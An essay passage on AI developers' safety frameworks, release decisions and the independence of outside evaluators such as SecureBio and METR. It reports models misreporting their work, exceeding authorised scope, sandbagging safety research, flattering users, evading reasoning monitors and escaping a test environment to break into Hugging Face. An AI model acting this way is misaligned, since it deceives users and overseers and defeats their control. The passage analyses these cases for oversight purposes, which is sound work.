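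Launch announcements tend to make broader claims than either framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the company's most aligned and tells customers they can delegate tasks to it with greater confidence. Part of its evidence is the test in which Astra never went beyond its authorised target. A customer who read no further would not learn that Astra did go out of scope in the UK AI Security Institute's exercises. "Most aligned" also compares Astra only with earlier models.

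### Reaching the Critical threshold

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires sufficient safeguards for a Critical model even during development. OpenAI promised to halt further development of any such model until it had specified those safeguards. It had no Critical models at the time and expected to update the framework before it had one.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that its unreleased model Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. The same day, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI was therefore revising its acceptance criteria when it already had a model that might have to meet them.

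Queensland's managers were in a similar position when they weakened their criteria. Late revisions can also make criteria stricter, since people know more by then. OpenAI announced stronger monitoring and earlier safeguards along with the rewrite. A reader would need to see Astra assessed against both the old and new wording to tell whether the rewrite made the criteria weaker or stricter.

A Critical rating does not rule out a release. According to the system card for GPT-6.2, as quoted by thezvi, both versions of the model reached Critical for cybersecurity, and OpenAI released them in November 2026 with what it described as its strongest safeguards yet. It planned to offer a version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests only to a small group it had approved separately. The safety of the release therefore depends much more on filters, monitoring and user vetting than on limits to what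 the model can do.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four thresholds. A model reaches one if it can:

- significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons;
- replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to make new ones;
- plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, because people rely on it and give it access to sensitive systems;
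- automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, especially in AI.

Anthropic publishes a system card with a new model, but its main attestation is a risk report published every three to six months. The report covers all of the company's released models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than earlier models. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks.

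Specialists inside the company draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and the company's plans can go ahead. Normally they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, only after approving the report. The board and the trust must also approve if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors' models already pose.

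At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the complete report, and the company promises to protect those who report breaches of the policy. The report gives staff specific claims they can challenge, which most of the Nimrod's crews and engineers did not have.

The claim in these reports also differs from OpenAI's. Anthropic describes the risk that remains after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. It could conclude that a model poses a significant risk but should still be released, and it promises to say so openly if so. Such a statement would be close to a waiver, the kind of written comparison that Queensland's board never made. But a reader who takes Anthropic's approval to mean that the model is safe could be badly misled.

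The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses similar thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case, and the "appropriate corporate governance function" must find it adequate before general release. Outsiders cannot tell from this phrase who signs off. Google has also sometimes published its documents late. TechCrunch reported in 2025 that Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March but did not publish a model card, its equivalent of a system card, until several weeks later. Google said it considered the release experimental, but people were already using the model and still needed the information.

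### Why Anthropic changed its commitments

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. A later version, from before the 2026 rewrite, gave the company some leeway if it could not introduce the required safeguards immediately, provided it acted promptly to reduce the risk to acceptable levels until it could. Both versions based the decision on Anthropic's own models and safeguards, regardless of what its competitors did.

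Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. One of its industry-wide recommendations is that developers make a strong argument that a model which automates AI research will not enable a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own. But if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model, it promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make such an argument.

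Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on the combined actions of all developers. In its view, if one company pauses and the others don't, the least careful developers set the pace of development, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Critics objected that Anthropic's employees had described the policy to them as an explicit commitment and invited outsiders to hold the company to it. People may have supported or joined Anthropic partly because they believed this.

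I think both sides have a point. A pause by one company out of several might well achieve little, and Anthropic is right to say so in advance. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none will pause, even if all would prefer to. The change also made Anthropic's releases less informative. Under the old policy, a release implied that the company considered its safeguards adequate. Now it could instead mean that Anthropic considers the risk too high but sees no benefit in stopping alone, and only the risk report can show which is true.

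The timing is also somewhat concerning. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3, Anthropic published a statement about its old threshold for automated AI research, recorded on the policy's web page (Anthropic (2026)). It had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. So the company replaced its rules just as its models were getting close to one of the limits. This doesn't show that it was trying to avoid the limit, and a rule that nobody can apply objectively does need replacing.

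By July the policy had reached version 3.4, its fifth version in less than five months. Some changes gave outsiders more power. Version 3.2, for example, lets the trust ask for an external review of a risk report. Other changes revised the criteria, such as the threshold for new biological weapons in version 3.3. Unlike Queensland's payroll managers, Anthropic publishes every version and explains its changes, so anyone can test a new model against an old threshold.

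Anthropic also admitted in 2024 that it had broken its own rules by finishing one round of tests three days late and running some tests without basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Omitting the techniques seems more serious than the delay because it makes the tests more likely to miss a dangerous ability.

### The GPT-4o update

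The formal thresholds do not help if a model fails in a way they do not cover. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI explained the decision on 2 May in a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The automated test results had looked good, and users had seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, in which the company gives it to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. But some of the expert testers who had tried the model by hand felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, so the testers had no figures to support their concern. The company went with the positive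 test results, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test results were weaker evidence than they seemed, because people often like being flattered and a sycophantic model would probably do well in a test of what users like. If a faulty version is more likely to pass than a sound one, a good result should slightly reduce confidence in the model. OpenAI had also started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and thought this had weakened the training signal that kept sycophancy in check. Both the training and the A/B test therefore favoured sycophancy.

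Like Roger Boisjoly before the Challenger launch, the testers had a justified worry that they could not quantify. The stakes were far lower, and OpenAI could withdraw the update within days, so launching on uncertain evidence was less reckless. However, hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT, including some in a fragile state of mind, and withdrawing the update could not undo the effects of advice they had already followed.

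The update probably fell outside the Preparedness Framework, which covers incremental updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. In the post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to give more weight to hands-on testing.

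### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the day before its developer conference, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because of the model's behaviour. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first.

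Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users about its work. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain said the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the article did not identify.

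This refusal makes OpenAI's approvals somewhat more credible, though a single case cannot show how often it turns down unready models.

Refusing was also easier than for most of the managers in earlier sections. GPT-6 Astra was only a few weeks old, so customers could keep using it, just as border officers could keep stamping passports when the EU postponed its Entry/Exit System. A misbehaving release would also have been especially embarrassing that autumn. In July two OpenAI models had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Another had gained access to an Australian health database. A harder test would be whether OpenAI would refuse a model when it was badly behind its competitors.

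On 17 November, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the next model in the series. GPT-6.2 was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, which seems similar to one of the faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1. Passages of the card that thezvi quotes describe other regressions. GPT-6.2 was at first worse at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, and OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the model refuses. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning.

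OpenAI described its release standard only as a "bar", without figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 had missed or a lower one. OpenAI may have applied the same standard to both, since GPT-6.1 could have scored much worse on the same tests or failed in more serious ways. The company could settle this by publishing the two models' results side by side. Developers have little reason to write a system card for a model they never release, but a rejected model's scores would help readers locate the standard better than another list of passes.

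OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the card appeared, describes a stricter process. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The earlier reviews address a gap, because the models that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing, before any launch decision. A readiness review just before launch makes sense for a website, but an AI model can do serious damage earlier, so someone has to attest that it is safe enough to test.

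### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. On 10 November, it said in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

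Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The second condition requires that the company "observe or expect" progress at twice the usual rate, meaning two years' progress in one, and that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. If better algorithms and more computing power together normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, the doubled rate would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). This is a much stronger condition than doubling researchers' productivity, because progress also depends on other things, such as how many chips the company has.

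The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because a company can cross a threshold and still consider the risk low. A threshold concerns what models can do or how fast they are improving, whereas a risk rating also takes safeguards into account. But the policy already included the words "or expect" in August, which raises the question of what Anthropic expected then and why it changed its mind in three months. METR, an outside evaluator, concluded in November that the August report had understated the acceleration.

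Counting expected progress is a cautious way to apply a threshold, since a company that waits to observe the acceleration may have too little time to respond. OpenAI similarly treats a model as having reached a threshold when it cannot rule this out. However, nobody can check an expectation against test results. The company might have expected too little progress in August or too much in November, and an outsider would need to see its internal forecasts to judge.

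Developers' thresholds also differ, even when they sound alike. OpenAI's Critical level for AI research requires a roughly fivefold speed-up if humans are still doing some of the work, while Anthropic's threshold requires only a twofold one. If both companies were progressing at three times the normal rate, Anthropic would have to announce that it had crossed its threshold and OpenAI would not. Someone comparing the announcements could easily conclude that Anthropic's models were more dangerous. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released after rating it High for AI research.

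### Pressure to release

The clearest public evidence of shortened testing concerns OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had cut safety testing from months to days. Some testers had less than a week with its new model o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. The Decoder also reported on the shorter reviews and included a reply from Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, who thought the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

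OpenAI's explanation was that automation had made testing more efficient. That's plausible, since software can run in an afternoon what once took a team weeks. The Preparedness Framework cites more frequent releases as a reason to rely on automated tests that work at "a faster cadence", with slower studies only occasionally. But automation mainly speeds up tests that already exist. Finding an ability that nobody expected still takes people time, as it did in the two months with GPT-4.

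OpenAI's rules also allow it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the competitor's. These conditions are serious, but they still allow OpenAI's safeguards to fall to just above those of its least careful competitor.

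California has sued OpenAI over its safety record. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and accused the company of putting growth and rapid development before safety. OpenAI's actions that autumn only partly fit these allegations, since the company held back GPT-6.1 and says its new requirements are slowing its releases.

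OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and says that this put it at a competitive disadvantage. It did so without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents. Both companies have therefore accepted some delay, although a pause of weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than abandoning a model.

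Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, have proposed common standards so that careful companies do not fall behind. Under their plan, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed each set level of capability. The levels would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code. The proposal also does not settle who would enforce the limits.

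## What outside evaluators can vouch for before an AI release

Outsiders can check a company's test scores only if the company gives them access. Before a major release, OpenAI and Anthropic often give access to a few outside evaluators, mostly small non-profits and government institutes. Each evaluator answers a handful of questions about the model versions it received, in the time it had, and does not attest that the model is ready. The developer usually influences which versions the evaluator receives, how much time it has, and what it may publish.

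### From access agreement to published report

Before an outside evaluation starts, the developer and evaluator agree on which versions of the model the evaluator will receive, how long it will have access, what it will be paid, if anything, and what it may publish. Brundage and colleagues observed in January 2026 that developers usually settle these terms in one-off contracts that the public rarely sees.

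The choice of versions matters most when the evaluator is looking for a dangerous ability. Testing a version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but not how much of that a customer could get from the product. That requires testing a version with all the safeguards. An evaluator who receives only the protected version, however, can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the safeguards are blocking it.

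The evaluator then runs its tests, sometimes with the developer's advice on elicitation. It reports early findings, the developer fixes what it can, and the evaluator tests again. The developer may check the final report for errors and confidential material before publication. Many readers see only the developer's summary in the system card, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that such summaries can give little detail on how the evaluators reached their results.

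Fixing faults during the evaluation is good for users, but it makes the final report harder to interpret. A clean final result looks the same whether the evaluator found one fault in the first week or thirty. Thirty would suggest that the developer had checked its own model badly, so readers need the early results too.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has written a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. The developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest and answer a checklist about how it conducted the evaluation. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests whether AI models could help people misuse biology, follows AEF-1 in every assessment and adds rules of its own. Because the standard is voluntary, a small non-profit can't use it to make OpenAI grant more time,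 but it can report a shortage of time in its checklist answers.

### Four days with GPT-6 Astra

SecureBio assessed GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI had agreed to five business days of testing, but SecureBio received four and reduced the scope of its assessment. SecureBio noted in its disclosure, NPR reports, that under AEF-1 an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, designated Astra the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, but SecureBio was testing for a different danger.

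Four days is long enough to run existing tests. OpenAI protects its models against biological misuse with both trained refusals and separate filters. On one set of hazardous biology requests, GPT-6 Astra refused every time, even with the filters switched off. A version with neither protection scored 72.8% on the same set. Together, these results support the claim that the model was capable of the task and that its trained refusals worked on this test.

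A serious fault that outside evaluators find is real however quickly they find it, but a short evaluation is only weak evidence that the model has no others. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has another serious fault in biology, and that a team has a 10% chance of finding it on any given day if it exists. Four days without a finding would lower the chance that the fault exists to about 22%, and twenty days would lower it to about 5%.

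The example oversimplifies how faults are found. Some turn up as soon as somebody runs the right test, while others stay hidden for weeks because nobody has written that test yet. Extra days of testing help mainly with the hidden faults, such as the dangerous abilities that a GPT-4 tester said had emerged only after two months.

Other evaluators face similar limits. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, and said he expected this to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed the companies' bargaining power, which lets them almost dictate the terms because an evaluator who refuses a four-day test gets no test.

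### A fault found and repaired in GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio had more time with OpenAI's next release. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access on 26 October, sent OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model four days later.

The preliminary findings included a serious fault. SecureBio ran the same hazardous biology task on several versions of the model:

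| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Early version, filters off | 2.1% |
| Revised version, filters off | 100% |
| Three versions with full safeguards | 100% |
| Version with no biological safeguards | 0% |

OpenAI supplied the revised version after SecureBio reported the fault. The company may already have known about it, but this is still one of the clearest public cases of an outside evaluation preceding a specific repair. The early figure slightly overstates the danger because in some cases the model replaced the most dangerous part of a request with something harmless before helping, though SecureBio thought this help could still carry over to harmful uses.

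The full product's filters blocked all of these requests, so customers using it would not have got help even without the repair. The repair matters when the filters fail, or when OpenAI switches them off for customers it trusts. Suppose an attacker makes a million attempts and gets one in a thousand past the filters. If the model refuses 2.1% of those, 979 succeed, compared with ten if it refuses 99%. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because disguising a request well enough to pass the filters may also make the model less likely to refuse it.

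The revised version's perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because by then OpenAI knew which kind of request had exposed the fault. The company might have restored a general reluctance to help with dangerous biology, or merely taught the model to recognise requests like these, and the score would be 100% either way. Requests that OpenAI had never seen would be a better check. SecureBio did use other methods, including a second refusal test that mixes hazardous and harmless questions, and had virologists question the model by hand.

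SecureBio found mixed changes in what the model knows. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a virology test with an expert baseline of 21.6%. It scored roughly three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on that test but did worse on two other biology tests. SecureBio saw no step change, whereas Sequitur Research had found large improvements. A decision-maker who had commissioned only one of these evaluations would not have known about the disagreement.

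Even this longer evaluation covered only 15 weekdays, fewer than AEF-1's 20 business days. Only five of the 15 came after the day the launch candidates arrived. SecureBio delivered its final report on a Friday and the model launched the following Tuesday, so OpenAI would have had one full working day to deal with any new problem in the report. SecureBio published its account on 2 December, 15 days after the release. The evaluation could therefore inform OpenAI's decision, but not the decisions of customers who started using the model at launch.

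### How much an evaluator takes on trust

SecureBio tested model versions that OpenAI had prepared, and had to trust that they matched what customers would receive. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much an audit relies on this kind of trust.

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 go further, and at AAL-4 auditors could rule out material deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at either level. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Several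 of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in audits becoming more common.

By these definitions, SecureBio's assessments look like AAL-1. An auditor at that level is vulnerable to the problem that arose with the Nimrod, when BAE Systems did not disclose how many hazards were still open. Even an auditor who reads everything the company provides, which QinetiQ did not do, can miss what the company leaves out.

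### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, came closer to AAL-2 in the autumn of 2026, though on a single subject. It wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI helping with the research, and whether anything was likely to slow progress. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

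Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training, computing power and staffing, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews. thezvi quotes METR's list in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, including its note that Anthropic withheld a small number of items as too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR never tried the unreleased models and did not ask to. Two Anthropic researchers gathered much of the data and did some of the analysis. Although METR could interpret the evidence independently, it relied on Anthropic to produce it.

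Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumptions about how difficulty is spread across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

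METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. In informal polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. The two figures are compatible because the parts of a job that AI doesn't speed up limit the overall gain. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and did not speed up the other 45%, the whole job would go about twice as fast.

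All of these ranges include 2, the rate at which Anthropic's policy counts progress as dramatically accelerated. METR's evidence therefore made it plausible that the company had reached its threshold, but did not prove it.

METR also compared two versions of the same attestation. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described AI as speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just under 2 and called a higher true figure plausible. Brinsa writes that METR used numbers in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Both versions could be literally accurate, but the public one left out the doubt, and only someone with access to both could have noticed. The suppliers' reservations were similarly left out of what reached TSB's board.

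In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but disagreed about the early warning threshold, which it thought the models had plausibly already crossed. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

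METR (2026) had raised a related concern in May, when it reviewed the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report and did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of model use with too few people and overly coarse questions, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. By November, METR thought this was happening.

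Five days after METR published its November findings, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. METR's work may have hastened the announcement, but Anthropic had already said it was preparing its own report on the subject.

### What the redactions cost

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose the removals and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had cut most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

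Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risk that worried METR.

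This is a better reason for secrecy than companies usually have, because if a report explains which methods speed up AI research, other developers can copy them. But the same reason would justify withholding almost any evidence about what caused the acceleration, and readers can't tell whether each cut was necessary. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares at the time. It isn't obvious which way that would bias the company, because rapid progress attracts investors but alarms people who worry about safety.

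METR had lost much less to redaction in its other work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under formally stricter terms, since Anthropic could have vetoed all of it, but Anthropic removed nothing. The reviewers had relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, so they had less confidential information to disclose than an evaluator with deep access, who learns more that the company will want to hide.

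Redacted work can be checked without being published. Brundage and colleagues suggest sending the complete report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A second evaluator could also see the same evidence and state publicly whether it agrees. This would have been especially useful here because METR's own team was not unanimous. thezvi would have liked fewer redactions but thought the report was worth having despite them, and suggested that the US Congress subpoena the full text.

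### Government testers

A government institute does not depend on AI companies' business to survive. The best known is the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. OpenAI's system card has separate sections on the institute's tests of the model's alignment and of how well people can monitor its reasoning. The institute switched off the model's protective filters for its hacking tests, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, so those results apply more to the model itself than to the product with its filters on.

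The institute's testing of Astra is a fair example of what such testing can do. The institute caught the model exceeding its authorised scope, which OpenAI's own test had failed to detect, but missed that the model was covertly underperforming on safety research.

In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, does similar work and hires some outside expertise. It contracted SecureBio for biological evaluations. SecureBio has since won another contract, as part of a group that will spend three years helping the European Commission monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI. METR also works with the UK institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office.

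Governments gain skilled testers this way, but the governments' findings become less independent of the private evaluators' findings. For example, SecureBio's task for the Commission includes building its existing virology test into the Commission's assessments. If SecureBio and the Commission both report that a model did poorly on that test, their reports rest on the same evidence, and a flaw in the test would mislead both. TSB's board had the same problem when twelve executives signed off on the basis of one source of evidence.

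Government testers also have limited power. NPR reports that no law requires AI developers to accept outside evaluations, and the EU's AI Act only recommends them for large developers. An institute that relies on a company's consent has to negotiate for time and access, much as SecureBio does.

### Evaluators inside the company

In late summer 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved, several companies endorsed working more closely with outside evaluators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in an essay on 12 September that outside evaluators work inside the leading laboratories, and named METR as a suitable candidate. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the idea. Later that month, six companies promised the White House they would work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

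An embedded evaluator can see things that an outsider running a four-day test can't. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during testing, before any outside evaluator would normally have received a launch candidate. Someone with an employee's access could look at how the company uses unreleased models, read the arguments over a release as they happen, and notice when staff repeatedly accept the same exception. But the evaluator could also get used to these exceptions, as the shuttle's engineers got used to damaged O-rings in Diane Vaughan's account.

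Anthropic announced the first such partnership in mid-September, with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. When NPR asked about this, Anthropic did not respond and Accenture pointed to the two companies' press releases, which do not mention the potential conflict of interest.

METR's position was less settled. McCandlish stressed that METR's eleven-week assessment had begun well before the embedding plan and was separate from it. Jurkovic and colleagues had also done their review without the access Anthropic described in its announcement on independent evaluators. They expected different terms for METR's future work. In November, OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors, including Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

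On 18 September more than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, set out their terms in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for five things:

- evaluators whom no AI company owns or governs, who have no other significant business with these companies and whose pay does not depend on their findings;
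- several evaluators with different expertise, who are free to report where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff;
- openness about methods, access and findings, with direct contact with the company's board;
- protection from lawsuits or loss of funding after an unflattering report;
- the same access as the senior employees who assess comparable risks.

The Accenture partnership appears to break the first of these conditions, if its other work for Anthropic counts as significant. METR's assessment is harder to judge. The letter allows a time-limited redaction process to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, security and public safety. McCandlish's reasons arguably fit those exceptions, so a company could accept the letter's terms and still remove most of the evidence.

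### The dispute over conflicts of interest

Many of the letter's signatories run or work for organisations that evaluate AI, and the forum that published the letter also wrote AEF-1, the standard they use to declare their independence. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 has gaps that other fields closed long ago.

The most obvious gap in AEF-1's checklist concerns employment. Evaluators state whether any of the evaluation's staff work for the developer or its direct competitors at the same time. Someone who left the developer last month, or who hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. During METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, and the answer on the checklist was still "No". By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous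 48 months.

Competitors' ties to evaluators are another problem. AEF-1 bars a developer from controlling its evaluator but does not expressly bar a rival from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still has that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the assessment. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that no public evidence shows Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart specialists use a stricter rule when they write treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but cannot vote on the relevant recommendations.

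Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that AEF-1 does not address an evaluator's hope of being invited back.

Bak-Coleman wrote this second post after people involved in the forum answered an earlier one by pointing to AEF-1. The standard can be defended more fully, because its general rule requires evaluators to clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. A job offer from the company under review surely counts, whether or not the checklist has a question about it. METR seems to have read the rule this way, since Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosure. The forum also presents AEF-1 as a minimum and calls for more in its open letter.

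This defence works for evaluators as candid as METR, but a checklist is most useful with evaluators who disclose only what they are asked about. Bak-Coleman notes that a METR researcher who worked on the pilot risk report had recently left OpenAI, one of the companies it covered, and that this does not appear in the report's checklist. The omission need not have been deliberate, because the checklist has no question about recent employers. Asking about employers over the past four years and any current discussions about a new job would fix most of this problem.

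Evaluators depend on AI companies for future access, however they word their attestations. SecureBio can test the next model before its release only if OpenAI agrees, and METR does not pay for all the computing power it uses on the companies' products. Although METR takes no payment from the companies, it has disclosed that such benefits "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies", NPR reports.

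## How payment, selection and liability affect honesty

It is hard to judge from individual scandals whether evaluators' dependence on developers changes what they report, because nobody knows what the same evaluator would have written on different terms. The closest thing to an answer comes from western India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed the terms for some auditors of factory pollution, left them unchanged for others, and then checked both groups' readings (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

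### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and water, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution board. The board recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing a false report could lose its licence.

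Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost around 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements they reported.

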